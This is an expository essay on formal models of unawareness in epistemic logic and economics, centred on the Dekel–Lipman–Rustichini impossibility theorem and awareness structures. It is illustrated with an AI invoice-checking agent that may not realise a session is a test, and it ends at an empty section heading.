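# Modelling an agent that is unaware it is being tested: awareness, belief and the Dekel–Lipman–Rustichini theorem

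## What it means for an agent not to know that it is being tested

In epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge and belief) and economic theory, an agent is unaware of a possibility when it has no thought of it at all. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls this a lack of conception as opposed to a lack of information. Economists became interested in unawareness partly because of contracts. As Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) point out in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, people who fail to foresee a contingency cannot write a clause about it. Computer scientists became interested because they wanted logics that would suit people and machines with limited powers of reasoning. Both groups had inherited the state space as their way of modelling what an agent knows. It represents uncertainty well, but whether it can represent unawareness at all has been in dispute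 since the late 1990s.

Suppose an AI agent checks invoices for a company, and in one session its developers replace the real invoices with prepared ones to see how it behaves. The agent may not know that the session is a test for one of three reasons. It may be unsure, having wondered whether the session is a test without being able to tell. It may be wrong, having concluded that the work is live. Or its view of the world may not include the idea of a test, so that it has neither a doubt nor an opinion about whether this is one. The agent is unaware of the possibility, in the sense that matters here, only in the third case.

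In ordinary English, an agent is unaware that it is being tested if it is unsure, if it is wrong, or if it lacks the idea of being tested. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, separates being aware *that* something is the case, which is knowing a truth, from being aware *of* a claim, which is being in a position to think about it. The unsure agent and the mistaken agent are both aware of the claim that the session is a test, since an agent can't doubt or reject a claim without thinking about it. Being unsure also comes in degrees, and Schipper places unawareness at the far end of a scale that includes risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the agent can assign a probability to being in a test. Under ambiguity, it recognises the possibility but has trouble assigning a probability to it. Under unawareness, it can't assign a probability because it doesn't conceive of the possibility.

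### Four states

Let p be the claim that the invoice is valid and t the claim that the session is a test. Each may be true or false, which gives four combinations. A state is a complete description of one way things might be, and the state space is the set of all states.

| | Test (t) | Live work (not t) |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice valid (p) | w1 | w2 |
| Invoice not valid (not p) | w3 | w4 |

Suppose the invoice is valid, so the true state is w1. An event is a set of states, and in this framework each claim corresponds to the event containing exactly the states where it is true. So p corresponds to {w1, w2}, and t corresponds to {w1, w3}.

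What the agent knows enters through a possibility correspondence, P. For each state w, P(w) is the set of states that the agent considers possible when w is the true one. The agent knows an event E at w if every state in P(w) lies in E. Collecting all the states where this holds gives the knowledge operator:

K(E) = {w : P(w) ⊆ E}

K(E) is itself a set of states, and so an event, which means we can apply K to it. K(K(E)) is the event that the agent knows that it knows E, and K(not K(E)) is the event that the agent knows that it does not know E.

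The first agent is unsure whether it is being tested. It has examined the invoice and can tell whether the invoice is valid, but it has no evidence about whether the session is a test. So P(w1) and P(w2) are both {w1, w2}, while P(w3) and P(w4) are both {w3, w4}. At w1 the agent knows p, because p is true in every state it considers possible. It does not know t, because it considers w2 possible, and it does not know "not t", because it considers w1 possible. K(t) is empty, since there is no state in which the agent knows t. So "the agent does not know t" is true in all four states, and the agent therefore knows in all four that it does not know t, as we would expect of an agent in doubt.

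Modelling an agent that wrongly believes it is not being tested requires a small change. Knowledge must be true, so the model requires that the true state always be among those the agent considers possible. If P(w) contains w and lies inside E, then E is true at w. Belief can be false, so for belief we drop this requirement and keep the rest of the definition. Let P(w1) and P(w2) both be {w2}, and P(w3) and P(w4) both be {w4}. At w1 the agent correctly believes p but incorrectly believes "not t", because the only state it considers possible, w2, is one of live work. Like the agent that is in doubt about t, this agent has a definite attitude to t, which the model can represent without difficulty.

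It is much less clear which set to give the unaware agent. It has found the invoice valid, which rules out w3 and w4. Nothing it believes separates w1 from w2, because they differ only over t. The natural choice for P(w1) is therefore {w1, w2}, and Elliott makes this choice in a structurally identical example. But we gave the same set to the agent in doubt. The two agents therefore have the same description in the model, although it fits only the agent in doubt. By the calculation above, an agent with this set knows that it does not know whether the session is a test. Dekel and colleagues show how odd this is for an unaware agent with the case of a man who has a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, but it seems absurd to add that he knows he does not know this, if the thought of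 such regulations never crossed his mind.

The problem comes from negative introspection, the principle that whenever an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, several economists hoped to model unawareness by choosing a correspondence P that violates this principle. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the idea with Watson, who draws no conclusion from the fact that a dog did not bark and a cat did not howl. The invoice agent can be like Watson if we suppose that only faulty invoices come with a signal. In a test, the planted error is so crude that the agent realises it is being tested. In live work, the bank sends a fraud alert, so the agent realises that the work is real. So P(w3) is {w3} and P(w4) is {w4}. When the invoice is valid, there is no signal and the agent infers nothing from its absence, so P(w1) and P(w2) both contain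 all four states.

Now K(t) is {w3}, because w3 is the only state where the agent knows that it is in a test. It does not know t at w1, w2 or w4, and w4 is the only one of these states where it knows that it does not know t. At w1, then, the agent does not know t and does not know that it does not know. It has no positive knowledge about t at any higher level either. This looks much more like unawareness, but Dekel and colleagues reject it for reasons that lead directly to their theorem. Another, more obvious drawback is that the agent had to lose its knowledge that the invoice is valid in order to look unaware of the test.

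### Believing things one cannot think

A second difficulty appears as soon as the unaware agent believes anything of substance. Return to the simple version, in which the agent has checked the invoice, believes p, and considers w1 and w2 possible. By the definition it believes every event that contains both of these states. Four states make sixteen events, and exactly four of them contain w1 and w2:

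- {w1, w2}, which is p
- {w1, w2, w3}, which is "p or t"
- {w1, w2, w4}, which is "p or not t"
- {w1, w2, w3, w4}, which is true whatever happens

The first event is not a problem, and neither is the last, which corresponds to "the invoice is valid or it is not", a claim we can reasonably expect the agent to accept. The other two are a problem because they correspond to claims that are partly about tests: "the invoice is valid or this session is a test" and "the invoice is valid or this session is not a test". An agent that cannot entertain t cannot entertain either claim, so it believes neither. Yet under the definition of belief, an agent that believes the invoice is valid also believes both.

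This problem differs from ordinary logical omniscience, the well-known defect that agents in such models believe all the consequences of what they believe, however remote. Real agents miss some consequences because they run out of time and memory. But the inference from p to "p or t" takes one trivial step, and Elliott observes that no amount of time, memory or logical skill would help an agent that lacks the distinction between t and not t. Economists in particular have wanted to study unawareness separately from errors in reasoning. According to Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, a chapter for a handbook of epistemic logic, they tend to assume that agents make no errors in processing information about events they can conceive, and use unawareness only for events the agents cannot conceive.

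Someone may object that the trouble started earlier, when claims were identified with sets of states. "The session is a test or it is not" is true in all four states, as is "the invoice is valid or it is not". If claims are sets of states, the two are the same object of belief, so an agent that believes the second also believes the first. Those who find this unacceptable will want a finer account of what beliefs are about, and the choice of account matters a great deal. A defender of the coarse account can reply that the two tautologies are one claim under two descriptions, and that the agent believes it under the description it can understand. But "p or t" remains a problem, because this reply is not available for it. Elliott notes that the unaware agent could not plausibly believe it under any description.

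### Explicit and implicit belief

One common response is to accept the result but reinterpret the operator as describing what the agent believes implicitly, rather than what it actually has in mind. An agent's implicit beliefs are the information contained in the beliefs it does have. The agent explicitly believes that the invoice is valid, so it implicitly believes that the invoice is valid or this session is a test. Levesque (1984) proposed a logic for the two kinds of belief in artificial intelligence, in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, as an alternative to the usual possible-worlds treatment, partly to reduce the computation needed. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, extended Levesque's logic, and in a second logic added the idea that one must be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. In their approach, an agent explicitly knows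 a claim when it implicitly knows the claim and is aware of it.

Elliott accepts the word "implicit" but argues that it has two senses. In the broad sense, the information in an agent's beliefs is everything those beliefs entail. In the narrow sense, it is only the part of this that the agent can represent. Suppose the invoice agent believes that valid invoices above a certain sum need a second signature, and that this invoice is valid and above that sum, but has not yet drawn the conclusion. Its belief that the invoice needs a second signature is then implicit in the narrow sense, because the agent could reach it by reasoning. "The invoice is valid or this session is a test" is implicit only in the broad sense, because the agent cannot reach it by reasoning with the distinctions it has.

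The difference affects how we judge the agent. If it pays the invoice without the second signature, it has failed by its own standards, though perhaps only slightly. If it fails to act on a claim about tests that it could not have framed, we have no basis for calling it irrational. Implicit belief was meant to pick out information that is available for use but not yet spelled out, so Elliott considers the narrow sense closer to its purpose. The reinterpretation therefore helps only partly. It makes the model's result true in the broad sense of implicit belief, but the model still does not distinguish information the agent has not yet used from information it could never use. Making that distinction requires representing what the agent is aware of.

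Elliott illustrates the distinction with two maps of Australia that are identical, except that the key of one includes a symbol for kangaroos. The symbol isn't used on either map. Its absence represents that there are no kangaroos on the map whose key includes it, but represents nothing on the other. An agent that believes it is not in a test resembles the map with the fuller key, and an agent unaware of tests resembles the other. Both may handle the invoice in the same way, but only the first is mistaken about its situation.

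Schipper objects more strongly to implicit knowledge. He compares having implicit knowledge without explicit knowledge to Isaac Newton announcing that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. Some authors have defended the notion by interpreting it as what an agent would know if it became aware. Schipper replies that becoming aware may itself change the agent's information. This seems right for the invoice agent. Once it had the idea of a test, it might notice that the supplier's address does not exist, and its knowledge would then differ from the implicit knowledge the model had assigned to it. Schipper concedes that his criticism is not entirely fair to Fagin and Halpern, who designed their structures for failures of reasoning more generally, where the idea of knowledge that an agent has not yet worked out has a clearer use.

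### Four senses of "awareness"

"Aware" has several meanings even within this literature. Elliott finds four in the full 1988 version of Fagin and Halpern's work, and all four can be described in terms of the invoice agent.

The agent may have the concepts it needs to entertain the claim that the session is a test. It may be attending to that claim while it works through the invoice. It may have considered the claim at some point and taken it into account in deciding what to do, rather than never having raised it or having raised it and forgotten. Finally, it may be able to derive the claim from its stored information within a given time. An agent with a dozen small clues in its records might fail to do this because it needs an hour to conclude that it is in a test and has only a minute.

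Being able to entertain a claim is the least demanding of the four, and the others presuppose it. An agent that cannot entertain t is therefore unaware of t in every sense, whereas an agent that has merely never considered t may have all the concepts it needs. What an agent can entertain does not depend on how well it reasons. Elliott explains the ability with a deliberately naive picture of the mind, which is not meant to describe how minds really work. In this picture, thoughts are sentences in an inner language, and an agent is aware of a claim if it has the words to compose a sentence with that meaning. It is aware of the claim even if the sentence is so long that it lacks the time or memory to complete it.

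From here on, "unaware" means unable to entertain a claim, unless another sense is named. One reason for this choice is that the usual formal conditions fit this sense best. For example, models standardly assume that an agent aware of a claim is also aware of its negation. Schipper's handbook chapter defends this by reading awareness as the ability to think about something, and it is hard to see how an agent could think that a session is a test without being able to think that it is not. Models often also assume that an agent aware of two claims is aware of their conjunction. This is plausible if awareness means being able to entertain a claim, but less so if it means attending to one, since an agent may attend to one claim in the morning and the other in the afternoon without ever attending to both together.

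Dekel and colleagues use the word slightly less strictly. By unawareness they mean failing to foresee a possibility, and their example is a doctor fifty years before their paper who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. They set aside the case where someone asks her what AIDS is, because she would then surely know that she doesn't know. Likewise, a user who asks the invoice agent whether the session is a test presents that possibility to it. An agent can fail to foresee something even if it has every concept needed to think of it, so their usage is closer to the sense in which being unaware means not having considered the possibility. A trained AI system could be unaware of its test in one of these senses and aware in another, so evidence about such systems has to be sorted by the sense it concerns.

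Whichever sense we choose, a model of unawareness can satisfy attractive conditions trivially. If the agent is aware of everything, any rule of the form "an agent unaware of a claim does such and such" holds because it never applies. A model can also let the agent be unaware of something, but only by making it know and believe nothing at all. An agent that checks invoices is unaware of some things but knows and believes others, so a useful model must allow it, at w1, to be unaware of t while being aware of p and believing p. This is non-trivial unawareness, and Dekel and colleagues set out to show that standard state-space models cannot provide it.

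## The theorem that one state space leaves no room for unawareness

Economists who hoped to model unawareness by violating negative introspection could not use their usual correspondences. In those, the sets P(w) form a partition, dividing the state space into non-overlapping blocks, so the agent always satisfies negative introspection. Dekel and colleagues examined correspondences that are not partitions, using an example about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson that they adapted from the economist John Geanakoplos. The example has a flaw that no other choice of correspondence can remove.

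### Watson and the dog that did not bark

A human intruder would have made the dog bark, and a dog intruder would have made the cat howl. From the silence of both, Holmes concludes that nobody broke in, while Watson concludes nothing. Let a be the state with a human intruder, b the state with a dog intruder, and c the state with no intruder. Watson's possibility correspondence is

P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = {a, b, c}

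The true state is c. The event {a} is that there is a human intruder. Watson knows it only at a, so K({a}) = {a}. For any event E, ¬E denotes its complement, the set of states outside E. Then ¬K({a}), the event that Watson does not know of a human intruder, is {b, c}. He knows that this event holds only at b, where he hears the cat and realises that the intruder was a dog, which gives K(¬K({a})) = {b}. So at c he does not know that there is a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it. He has no knowledge at any further level either, because applying ¬K repeatedly to {a} alternates for ever between {b, c} and {a, c}, and c belongs to both.

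This suggests a demanding definition, which Dekel and colleagues try out. Watson is unaware of an event E in exactly those states where he does not know E, does not know that he does not know E, and so on without end. Let U(E) be the set of these states and Ω the set of all states. The definition gives the following results.

| Event E | K(E) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| {a} | {a} | {c} |
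| {b} | {b} | {c} |
| {c} | ∅ | ∅ |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | ∅ |
| {a, c} | {a} | {c} |
| {b, c} | {b} | {c} |
| Ω | Ω | ∅ |

Watson is unaware of {a} at c and nowhere else, as we wanted. But this makes U({a}) the event {c}, and U({c}) is empty. So at c Watson is unaware of the possibility of a human intruder, yet aware of being unaware of it. He does not know {c} in any state, because the only set P(w) that contains c also contains a and b. In these models an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so Watson knows that he does not know {c}. By the definition, this makes him aware of {c}. Dekel and colleagues object to his being aware of precisely which event he is unaware of, though not to his knowing that there is something he is unaware of.

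The version of the invoice agent that reasons like Watson has the same defect. The event that it is unaware of the test, t, is {w1, w2}, the two states where the invoice is valid and no signal comes. But {w1, w2} is also p, the event that the invoice is valid, and the agent is aware of p. The model uses the same event for "the agent is unaware of the test" and "the invoice is valid", so an agent that is aware of either is aware of both.

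### Three conditions on unawareness

Someone who likes the idea could blame the definition of U rather than the correspondence. Dekel and colleagues therefore stop defining unawareness. They let U be any operator that assigns to each event E a set of states U(E), the states where the agent is unaware of E, and they impose only three conditions on it. They call the first one plausibility:

U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E))

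For the invoice agent, this means that in any state where it is unaware of the claim that the session is a test, it does not know that the session is a test, and it does not know that it does not know. Dekel and colleagues regard this condition as obviously necessary for unawareness but not sufficient, since an agent might lack both pieces of knowledge for some other reason.

Their next condition is KU introspection:

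K(U(E)) = ∅

There is no state in which the agent knows that it is unaware of the claim that the session is a test. If there were, the agent would be unaware of the claim, because only true things can be known. But to know this it would have to think of the test, which would make it aware of the claim. The condition applies only to specific claims, so an agent may still know that there are things it has never thought of.

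Finally, they require AU introspection:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E))

If the agent is unaware of the claim that the session is a test, it is also unaware of its own unawareness of that claim. This condition is equivalent to A(U(E)) ⊆ A(E), where A(E), awareness of E, is the complement of U(E). So an agent that can entertain the thought "perhaps I have no idea that this is a test" can also entertain the thought that this is a test. That seems hard to deny, because the longer thought contains the shorter one. Some critics of the theorem rely on the fact that sets of states, unlike sentences, do not have parts in this way.

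KU introspection adds the least of the three. Possibility correspondences always satisfy monotonicity, the principle that if one event implies another, an agent that knows the first knows the second. Tada (2024), in *AU Introspection and Symmetry under non-trivial unawareness*, derives KU introspection from plausibility, monotonicity and the truth of whatever the agent knows. Suppose the agent knows that it is unaware of the test. By plausibility, being unaware implies (i) that it does not know t and (ii) that it does not know that it does not know t. By monotonicity, the agent knows both (i) and (ii). But whatever it knows is true, so (ii) is true, which contradicts its knowing (i).

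Dekel and colleagues report a more general version of the theorem by Tim van Zandt, which assumes only that what the agent knows about its own knowledge is true. They note that the Watson example satisfies plausibility and KU introspection and violates only AU introspection. They conclude that the main conflict is between AU introspection and possibility correspondences.

### The proof

Take any state-space model that satisfies the three conditions, and any event E.

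1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by the second half of plausibility, with U(E) in the place of E.
3. ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω), because K(U(E)) is empty by KU introspection, so its complement is the whole space.

Hence U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω): wherever the agent is unaware of anything, it does not know Ω.

Suppose the invoice agent is unaware of the test at w1. Then it is unaware of being unaware of the test, so it does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of the test. But "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the test" is true in all four states, which makes it the event Ω. So at w1 the agent does not know Ω.

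Either of two familiar principles now leads to triviality. The first is necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, under which the agent always knows what is true in every state. Necessitation makes ¬K(Ω) empty, and U(E) lies inside ¬K(Ω), so U(E) is empty too and the agent is never unaware of anything. The second is monotonicity. Every event F lies inside Ω, so by monotonicity an agent that knows any F also knows Ω. An agent that is unaware of some event does not know Ω, so it knows nothing. This is Theorem 1 of Dekel and colleagues.

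Every possibility correspondence satisfies both principles, because P(w) always lies inside Ω, and if P(w) lies inside an event, it also lies inside any event containing that one. So no correspondence that meets the three conditions leaves the agent unaware of anything, however its sets overlap.

The proof does not require that what the agent knows is true, so we can also read K as belief. We then have to accept the three conditions for belief, and the case for KU introspection becomes weaker, because half of it relied on knowledge being true. Using probabilities does not avoid necessitation, since Schipper points out that it also holds for believing something with at least a given probability, and for the operators economists use to model ambiguous belief.

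Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, rejects the second step of the proof. In his example, Watson is unaware of barking and unaware of the event that he is unaware of barking. There is no state in which he knows this second event, so the event that he does not know it is Ω. Watson knows Ω, as does anyone who knows that it is either raining or not. Plausibility therefore fails for the second event, although Watson has had no strange thoughts. Holliday argues that we find plausibility compelling here only because we confuse awareness of an event with awareness of a sentence. He compares Watson to a student who is aware of a number n, but who need not be aware of another number m just because n can be obtained from m.

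Holliday slightly weakens plausibility, keeps the other two conditions, and still gets non-trivial unawareness. His diagnosis depends on treating the object of knowledge as an event, whatever words we use to describe it, so anyone who rejects that assumption will locate the error elsewhere.

### Modica and Rustichini's earlier result

Aldo Rustichini had already published a related result with Salvatore Modica, in *Awareness and Partitional Information Structures* (1994). That paper defines awareness in terms of knowledge, whereas Dekel and colleagues leave U undefined. Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, explain the reasoning behind the definition. A person may be certain whether a claim is true, may be consciously uncertain about it, or may not have it in mind, in which case they will be surprised if it turns out to be true, or even false.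 Rustichini and Modica (1997), in *Awareness and Partitional Informational Structures*, start with an example in which a dog barks in one state and the subject hears it, while in the only other state the dog does not bark and the subject does not even think that it might.

On their definition an agent is aware of a claim if it knows the claim or knows that it does not know it. It is unaware otherwise:

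U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E))

The right-hand side is the same as in plausibility, but an equals sign has replaced the inclusion. It follows at once that an agent is aware of everything exactly when it satisfies negative introspection. Modica and Rustichini therefore wanted something weaker than negative introspection, and proposed symmetry:

U(E) = U(¬E)

Under symmetry, the invoice agent is unaware of the claim that the session is a test exactly when it is unaware of the claim that the session is not a test. Modica and Rustichini defend symmetry much as Schipper does, by reading awareness as having something present to mind. They report the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's objection that he is aware that 1 = 1 but certainly not aware that 1 ≠ 1 is possible. They answer that "possible" has two meanings in his argument.

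Suppose knowledge satisfies necessitation, monotonicity, truth and positive introspection (an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it). Then, on this definition of awareness, symmetry holds if and only if negative introspection does, so an agent that satisfies symmetry is aware of everything. Modica and Rustichini had shown that adding symmetry to the modal logic S4 gives S5, the logic that corresponds to partitions. *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory* (Bacharach and Mongin, 1994), the foreword to the journal issue that contained Modica and Rustichini's 1994 paper, presents the result as part of a critique of partitional knowledge.

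Tada's lemmas show how closely this result is related to Theorem 1. On the definition above, an agent that is aware of a claim knows that it is aware of it, so it is unaware of the claim exactly when it is unaware of being aware of it, or U(E) = U(A(E)). The negation of A(E) is U(E), so by symmetry U(A(E)) = U(U(E)). Therefore U(E) = U(U(E)), which implies AU introspection. Plausibility holds by definition, and KU introspection follows by the argument given earlier. All the premises of Theorem 1 then hold, and its conclusion follows by necessitation.

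Dekel and colleagues nevertheless consider the definition unconvincing, because it looks at only two levels of knowledge. They point to the event {a, b}, that there was an intruder of some kind. At c Watson does not know {a, b} and does not know that he does not know it, so by the definition he is unaware of it. The negation of {a, b} is {c}, that there was no intruder. Watson knows in every state that he does not know {c}, so he is aware of {c}. This violates symmetry, so on Modica and Rustichini's criteria we should reject the model.

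But one level further up, Watson does have knowledge about {a, b}. He never knows that he does not know {a, b}, and because this is true in every state, he knows that it is true. Dekel and colleagues admit that this is an odd sort of knowledge, but they still count it as knowledge about the intruder. On the definition that requires ignorance at every level, Watson is therefore aware of both {a, b} and {c}, and symmetry holds for every event in the table. They think the apparent failure of symmetry comes from Modica and Rustichini's definition, not from the model. They reject the model because it violates AU introspection, and add that symmetry, though appealing, is not relevant to the impossibility. Modica and Rustichini note that if symmetry holds, their definition is equivalent to ignorance at every level.

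Holliday raises a more serious problem for the definition, using an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable when the firm is hiding its losses by fraud. The same problem arises for the invoice agent. Suppose it has concluded that the session is live work, and believes that it knows this, although the session is a test. It does not know that the work is live, because that is false. It also does not know that it lacks this knowledge, because it believes that it has it. By Modica and Rustichini's definition, it is unaware of the claim that the work is live and, if symmetry holds, of the claim that the session is a test. Yet this agent has considered whether it is in a test and got the answer wrong, so the definition treats an agent that is wrong as one that is unaware. Modica and Rustichini acknowledge that they work with knowledge, which excludes false belief, and leave awareness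 based on belief as an open question. Holliday argues that switching from knowledge to belief would not repair the definition. Plausibility doesn't face this objection, because it is only a necessary condition.

### An escape, and how Theorem 2 closes it

By Theorem 1, anyone who accepts the three conditions and wants non-trivial unawareness must give up both necessitation and monotonicity. Tada gives up only necessitation, and illustrates this with a three-state example that has the same knowledge operator as the Watson model, except that the agent does not know Ω at c. Tada counts the example as non-trivial because the agent is unaware of some events. But at c the agent is unaware of every event, even Ω, and knows none. Such an agent couldn't know that an invoice is valid, so the example is trivial in the sense that matters for the invoice agent.

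Dekel and colleagues show that one can do better by giving up both principles. In their Example 2, the states are again a, b and c, and the knowledge operator differs from Watson's in two places:

K({a, c}) = {a, c} and K(Ω) = {a, b}

They stipulate that U({c}) = U({a, b}) = {c}, and that U(E) is empty for every other event. All three conditions hold. AU introspection, for instance, holds because the agent is unaware of something only at c, where it is unaware of {c}. Since {c} is the event of being unaware, the agent is unaware of being unaware. The model also satisfies symmetry, since {c} and {a, b} are complements. The unawareness is not trivial, because at c the agent knows {a, c} but is unaware of {c} and {a, b}.

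It is hard to tell whether this describes a possible agent or merely satisfies some equations. If we keep Watson's story, at c he knows that there was either a human intruder or none, but does not know that there was a human intruder, a dog intruder or none. To judge such cases, Dekel and colleagues ask what the events stand for, and so begin with claims instead. For every claim, they also include its negation, the claim that the agent knows it, the claim that the agent is unaware of it, and an obvious tautology about that claim alone, such as "if the session is a test, it is a test". They then assign to each claim the set of states in which it is true.

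With claims in view, a further condition suggests itself. An agent that is aware of a claim should know the obvious tautology about it. The invoice agent may be unaware of a great deal, but if it can entertain the claim that the invoice is valid, it should know that if the invoice is valid, it is valid. Since the tautology is true in every state, the corresponding condition on events, which Dekel and colleagues call weak necessitation, is

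¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω)

Example 2 violates it. At c the agent is aware of {a}, for example, but does not know Ω.

Theorem 2 is that adding weak necessitation to the three earlier conditions leaves only trivial unawareness, in which an agent that is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing. The earlier proof showed that an agent does not know Ω at any state where it is unaware of some event E. Weak necessitation implies that an agent that does not know Ω at a state is unaware of every event F there. So U(E) ⊆ U(F) for all E and F, which means all these sets are equal. Plausibility implies that an agent does not know any event of which it is unaware, so an agent that is unaware of every event knows nothing.

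At w1 the invoice agent should be unaware of t and aware of p. Because it is aware of p, it knows the tautology that if the invoice is valid, then the invoice is valid. The event for this tautology is Ω, so the agent knows Ω. But because it is unaware of t, it does not know Ω, which is a contradiction.

Dekel and colleagues could have reached the conclusion faster by assuming that an agent unaware of a claim does not know even the tautologies about it. They don't, because they find it hard to say what it would mean to know or not know such a tautology. Perhaps an agent with no idea of a test could still recognise "if it is a test, it is a test" as true from its form alone, or perhaps the sentence cannot be expressed in the agent's inner language. Weak necessitation doesn't require an answer, because it concerns only what the agent is aware of.

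### Real states and event sufficiency

A model built from claims becomes an ordinary state-space model under two assumptions, and Dekel and colleagues call a model that satisfies both "standard". The first assumption, real states, is that in every state each claim is either true or false, but not both, so "not t" is true in exactly the states where t is not, and the obvious tautologies are true everywhere. The second, event sufficiency, is that if two claims are true in exactly the same states, the agent knows them in exactly the same states and is unaware of them in exactly the same states. Given both assumptions, we can discard the claims and keep only the events, because the set of states where a claim is true determines the states in which the agent knows it and those in which the agent is aware of it.

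The contradiction about the invoice agent depends on both real states and event sufficiency. By KU introspection, there is no state where it is true that the agent knows it is unaware of the test. Under real states, every claim is true or false in every state, so "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the test" is true in every state. The claim "if the invoice is valid, it is valid" is also true in every state. The first claim is partly about tests and the second is only about the invoice, but by event sufficiency the agent knows one exactly when it knows the other. Without event sufficiency, it could know the claim about the invoice and not know the claim about the test, as we would expect of an agent that has no idea of a test.

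Dekel and colleagues argue that giving up real states is at least as natural as giving up event sufficiency, even though event sufficiency looks like the source of the problem and, they grant, may seem less intuitive. In a standard model, the same states serve as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent is unaware of the test, its descriptions, unlike the analyst's, should leave out the claim that the session is a test. The claim should then be neither true nor false in the states the agent considers possible, which contradicts real states.

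Once states represent the world as the agent sees it, the principles that caused the trouble become more attractive. If two claims are true in the same states, the agent regards them as equivalent, so it makes sense that it knows both or neither. If a claim is true in all the states, the agent regards it as always true, so it makes sense that the agent knows it. This is a good argument that the real states assumption can be rejected, but it supports event sufficiency only where the states are the agent's own. If the states are the analyst's, two claims may be true in the same states even though the agent has never thought of one of them, and Dekel and colleagues give no reason to think that it must then know both or neither.

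The theorem doesn't show which assumption to drop. Schipper notes that Fagin and Halpern's models drop event sufficiency, because they specify separately which sentences the agent is aware of. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model with one real and one subjective state, in which unawareness is non-trivial and counterparts of all their conditions hold. They offer it only to show the limits of the impossibility result, and consider their conditions necessary but not sufficient for an interesting model of unawareness. In their view, the usefulness of such models depends on whether they can support a theory of decision. Both approaches assume that the conditions must hold in every state of the model. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) rejects this assumption.

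## Giving the agent its own vocabulary or its own states

A standard model uses the same states to describe the world for the analyst, who knows about the test, and for the agent, who has no concept of one. One way to separate the two descriptions is to keep the analyst's states and add a list of the sentences that the agent can entertain, which drops the event sufficiency assumption. Another is to give the agent its own states that leave out tests, which drops the real states assumption. Computer scientists developed the first approach and economists the second, but the resulting models are more similar than they look.

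### A list of sentences

Fagin and Halpern's awareness structures, in the full 1988 version, add a set of sentences, called the awareness set, to each state of an ordinary state-space model. The agent implicitly knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every state the agent considers possible. The agent is aware of a sentence if the sentence is in its awareness set. It explicitly knows the sentences that it both implicitly knows and is aware of.

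For the tested agent, we can keep the four states and the correspondence of the agent that has checked the invoice, so P(w1) and P(w2) are {w1, w2}, and P(w3) and P(w4) are {w3, w4}. In every state, the awareness set contains every sentence built from p with "not", "and", "or", "the agent knows that" and "the agent is aware that", but no sentence that contains t. This gives the following results at w1.

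| Sentence | True in | Implicitly known | In the awareness set | Explicitly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | w1, w2 | yes | yes | yes |
| p or t | w1, w2, w3 | yes | no | no |
| p or not p | all four | yes | yes | yes |
| t or not t | all four | yes | no | no |
| the agent does not know t | all four | yes | no | no |

"p or not p" and "t or not t" are true in exactly the same states, but the agent explicitly knows only the first, so event sufficiency fails. The last row removes the oddity that troubled Dekel and colleagues, because the unaware agent no longer knows that it does not know whether the session is a test. The agent in doubt does know this. It has the same correspondence P as the unaware agent, but its awareness set also contains the sentences about t. The two agents are therefore distinguishable in this model, as they were not in the original four-state model.

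The proof of the theorem also fails. The sentence "The agent does not know that it is unaware of t" is still true in every state, but it is not on the list, so the agent can know "p or not p" without knowing this sentence.

Dekel and colleagues had left open whether an agent with no idea of a test could recognise "if it is a test, it is a test" as true. Here the agent does not, because the sentence is not on its list. Schipper mentions a variant by van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2013) that gives the opposite answer. In their "speculative" knowledge, an agent always knows tautologies, even those containing terms it is unaware of.

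### What the list leaves open

We wrote the agent's list by following a rule, but Fagin and Halpern's definition doesn't require one. An awareness set may contain "p and t" without "t and p". Schipper sees a possible use for this, because people who read a page of search results often stop at the first satisfactory one, so what they become aware of depends on the order. But an analyst can also choose any of the sentences that the agent implicitly knows at w1, make them its awareness set, and so have the agent explicitly know exactly those sentences. Without restrictions, the model predicts only that the agent will not explicitly know anything that is false in a state it considers possible. The model can therefore fit an agent that knows two things but never puts them together just as well as it fits an agent that has no idea of a test.

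The usual remedy imposes two restrictions. The first is that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic claim in it. The second is that its awareness set is the same in all the states it considers possible, so it knows what it is aware of. Our list satisfies both. Symmetry follows from the first restriction, since a sentence and its negation contain the same basic claims.

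The sets P(w) also form a partition here, so the agent satisfies a weak form of negative introspection, meaning that if it is aware of a sentence but does not know it, it knows that it does not know it. It follows that the agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it knows the sentence or knows that it does not know it. Modica and Rustichini used this as their definition of awareness, and in their 1994 framework the definition and symmetry together implied that the agent was aware of everything. That does not follow here, because necessitation and monotonicity hold only for sentences on the agent's list. For example, the agent knows p without knowing "p or t".

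These restrictions are substantive claims about the agent. They require that an agent that can think of invoices and of tests can also think of every combination of the two, however long. Schipper himself asks whether being unable to connect one's thoughts may sometimes be part of being unaware. The restriction seems right for an agent that lacks the idea of a test. But if we want to model an agent that has the idea and fails to apply it to the invoice in front of it, the restriction rules that agent out, and a less regular list would be better.

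Another worry is that at w1 the agent implicitly knows that it is unaware of t, because this is true in every state it considers possible. Schipper finds the corresponding axiom hard to interpret, and it is hard to say what fact about the agent the axiom describes. It seems best to treat implicit knowledge here as a technical device for the analyst and to judge the model by what it implies about explicit knowledge.

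### Becoming aware partway through

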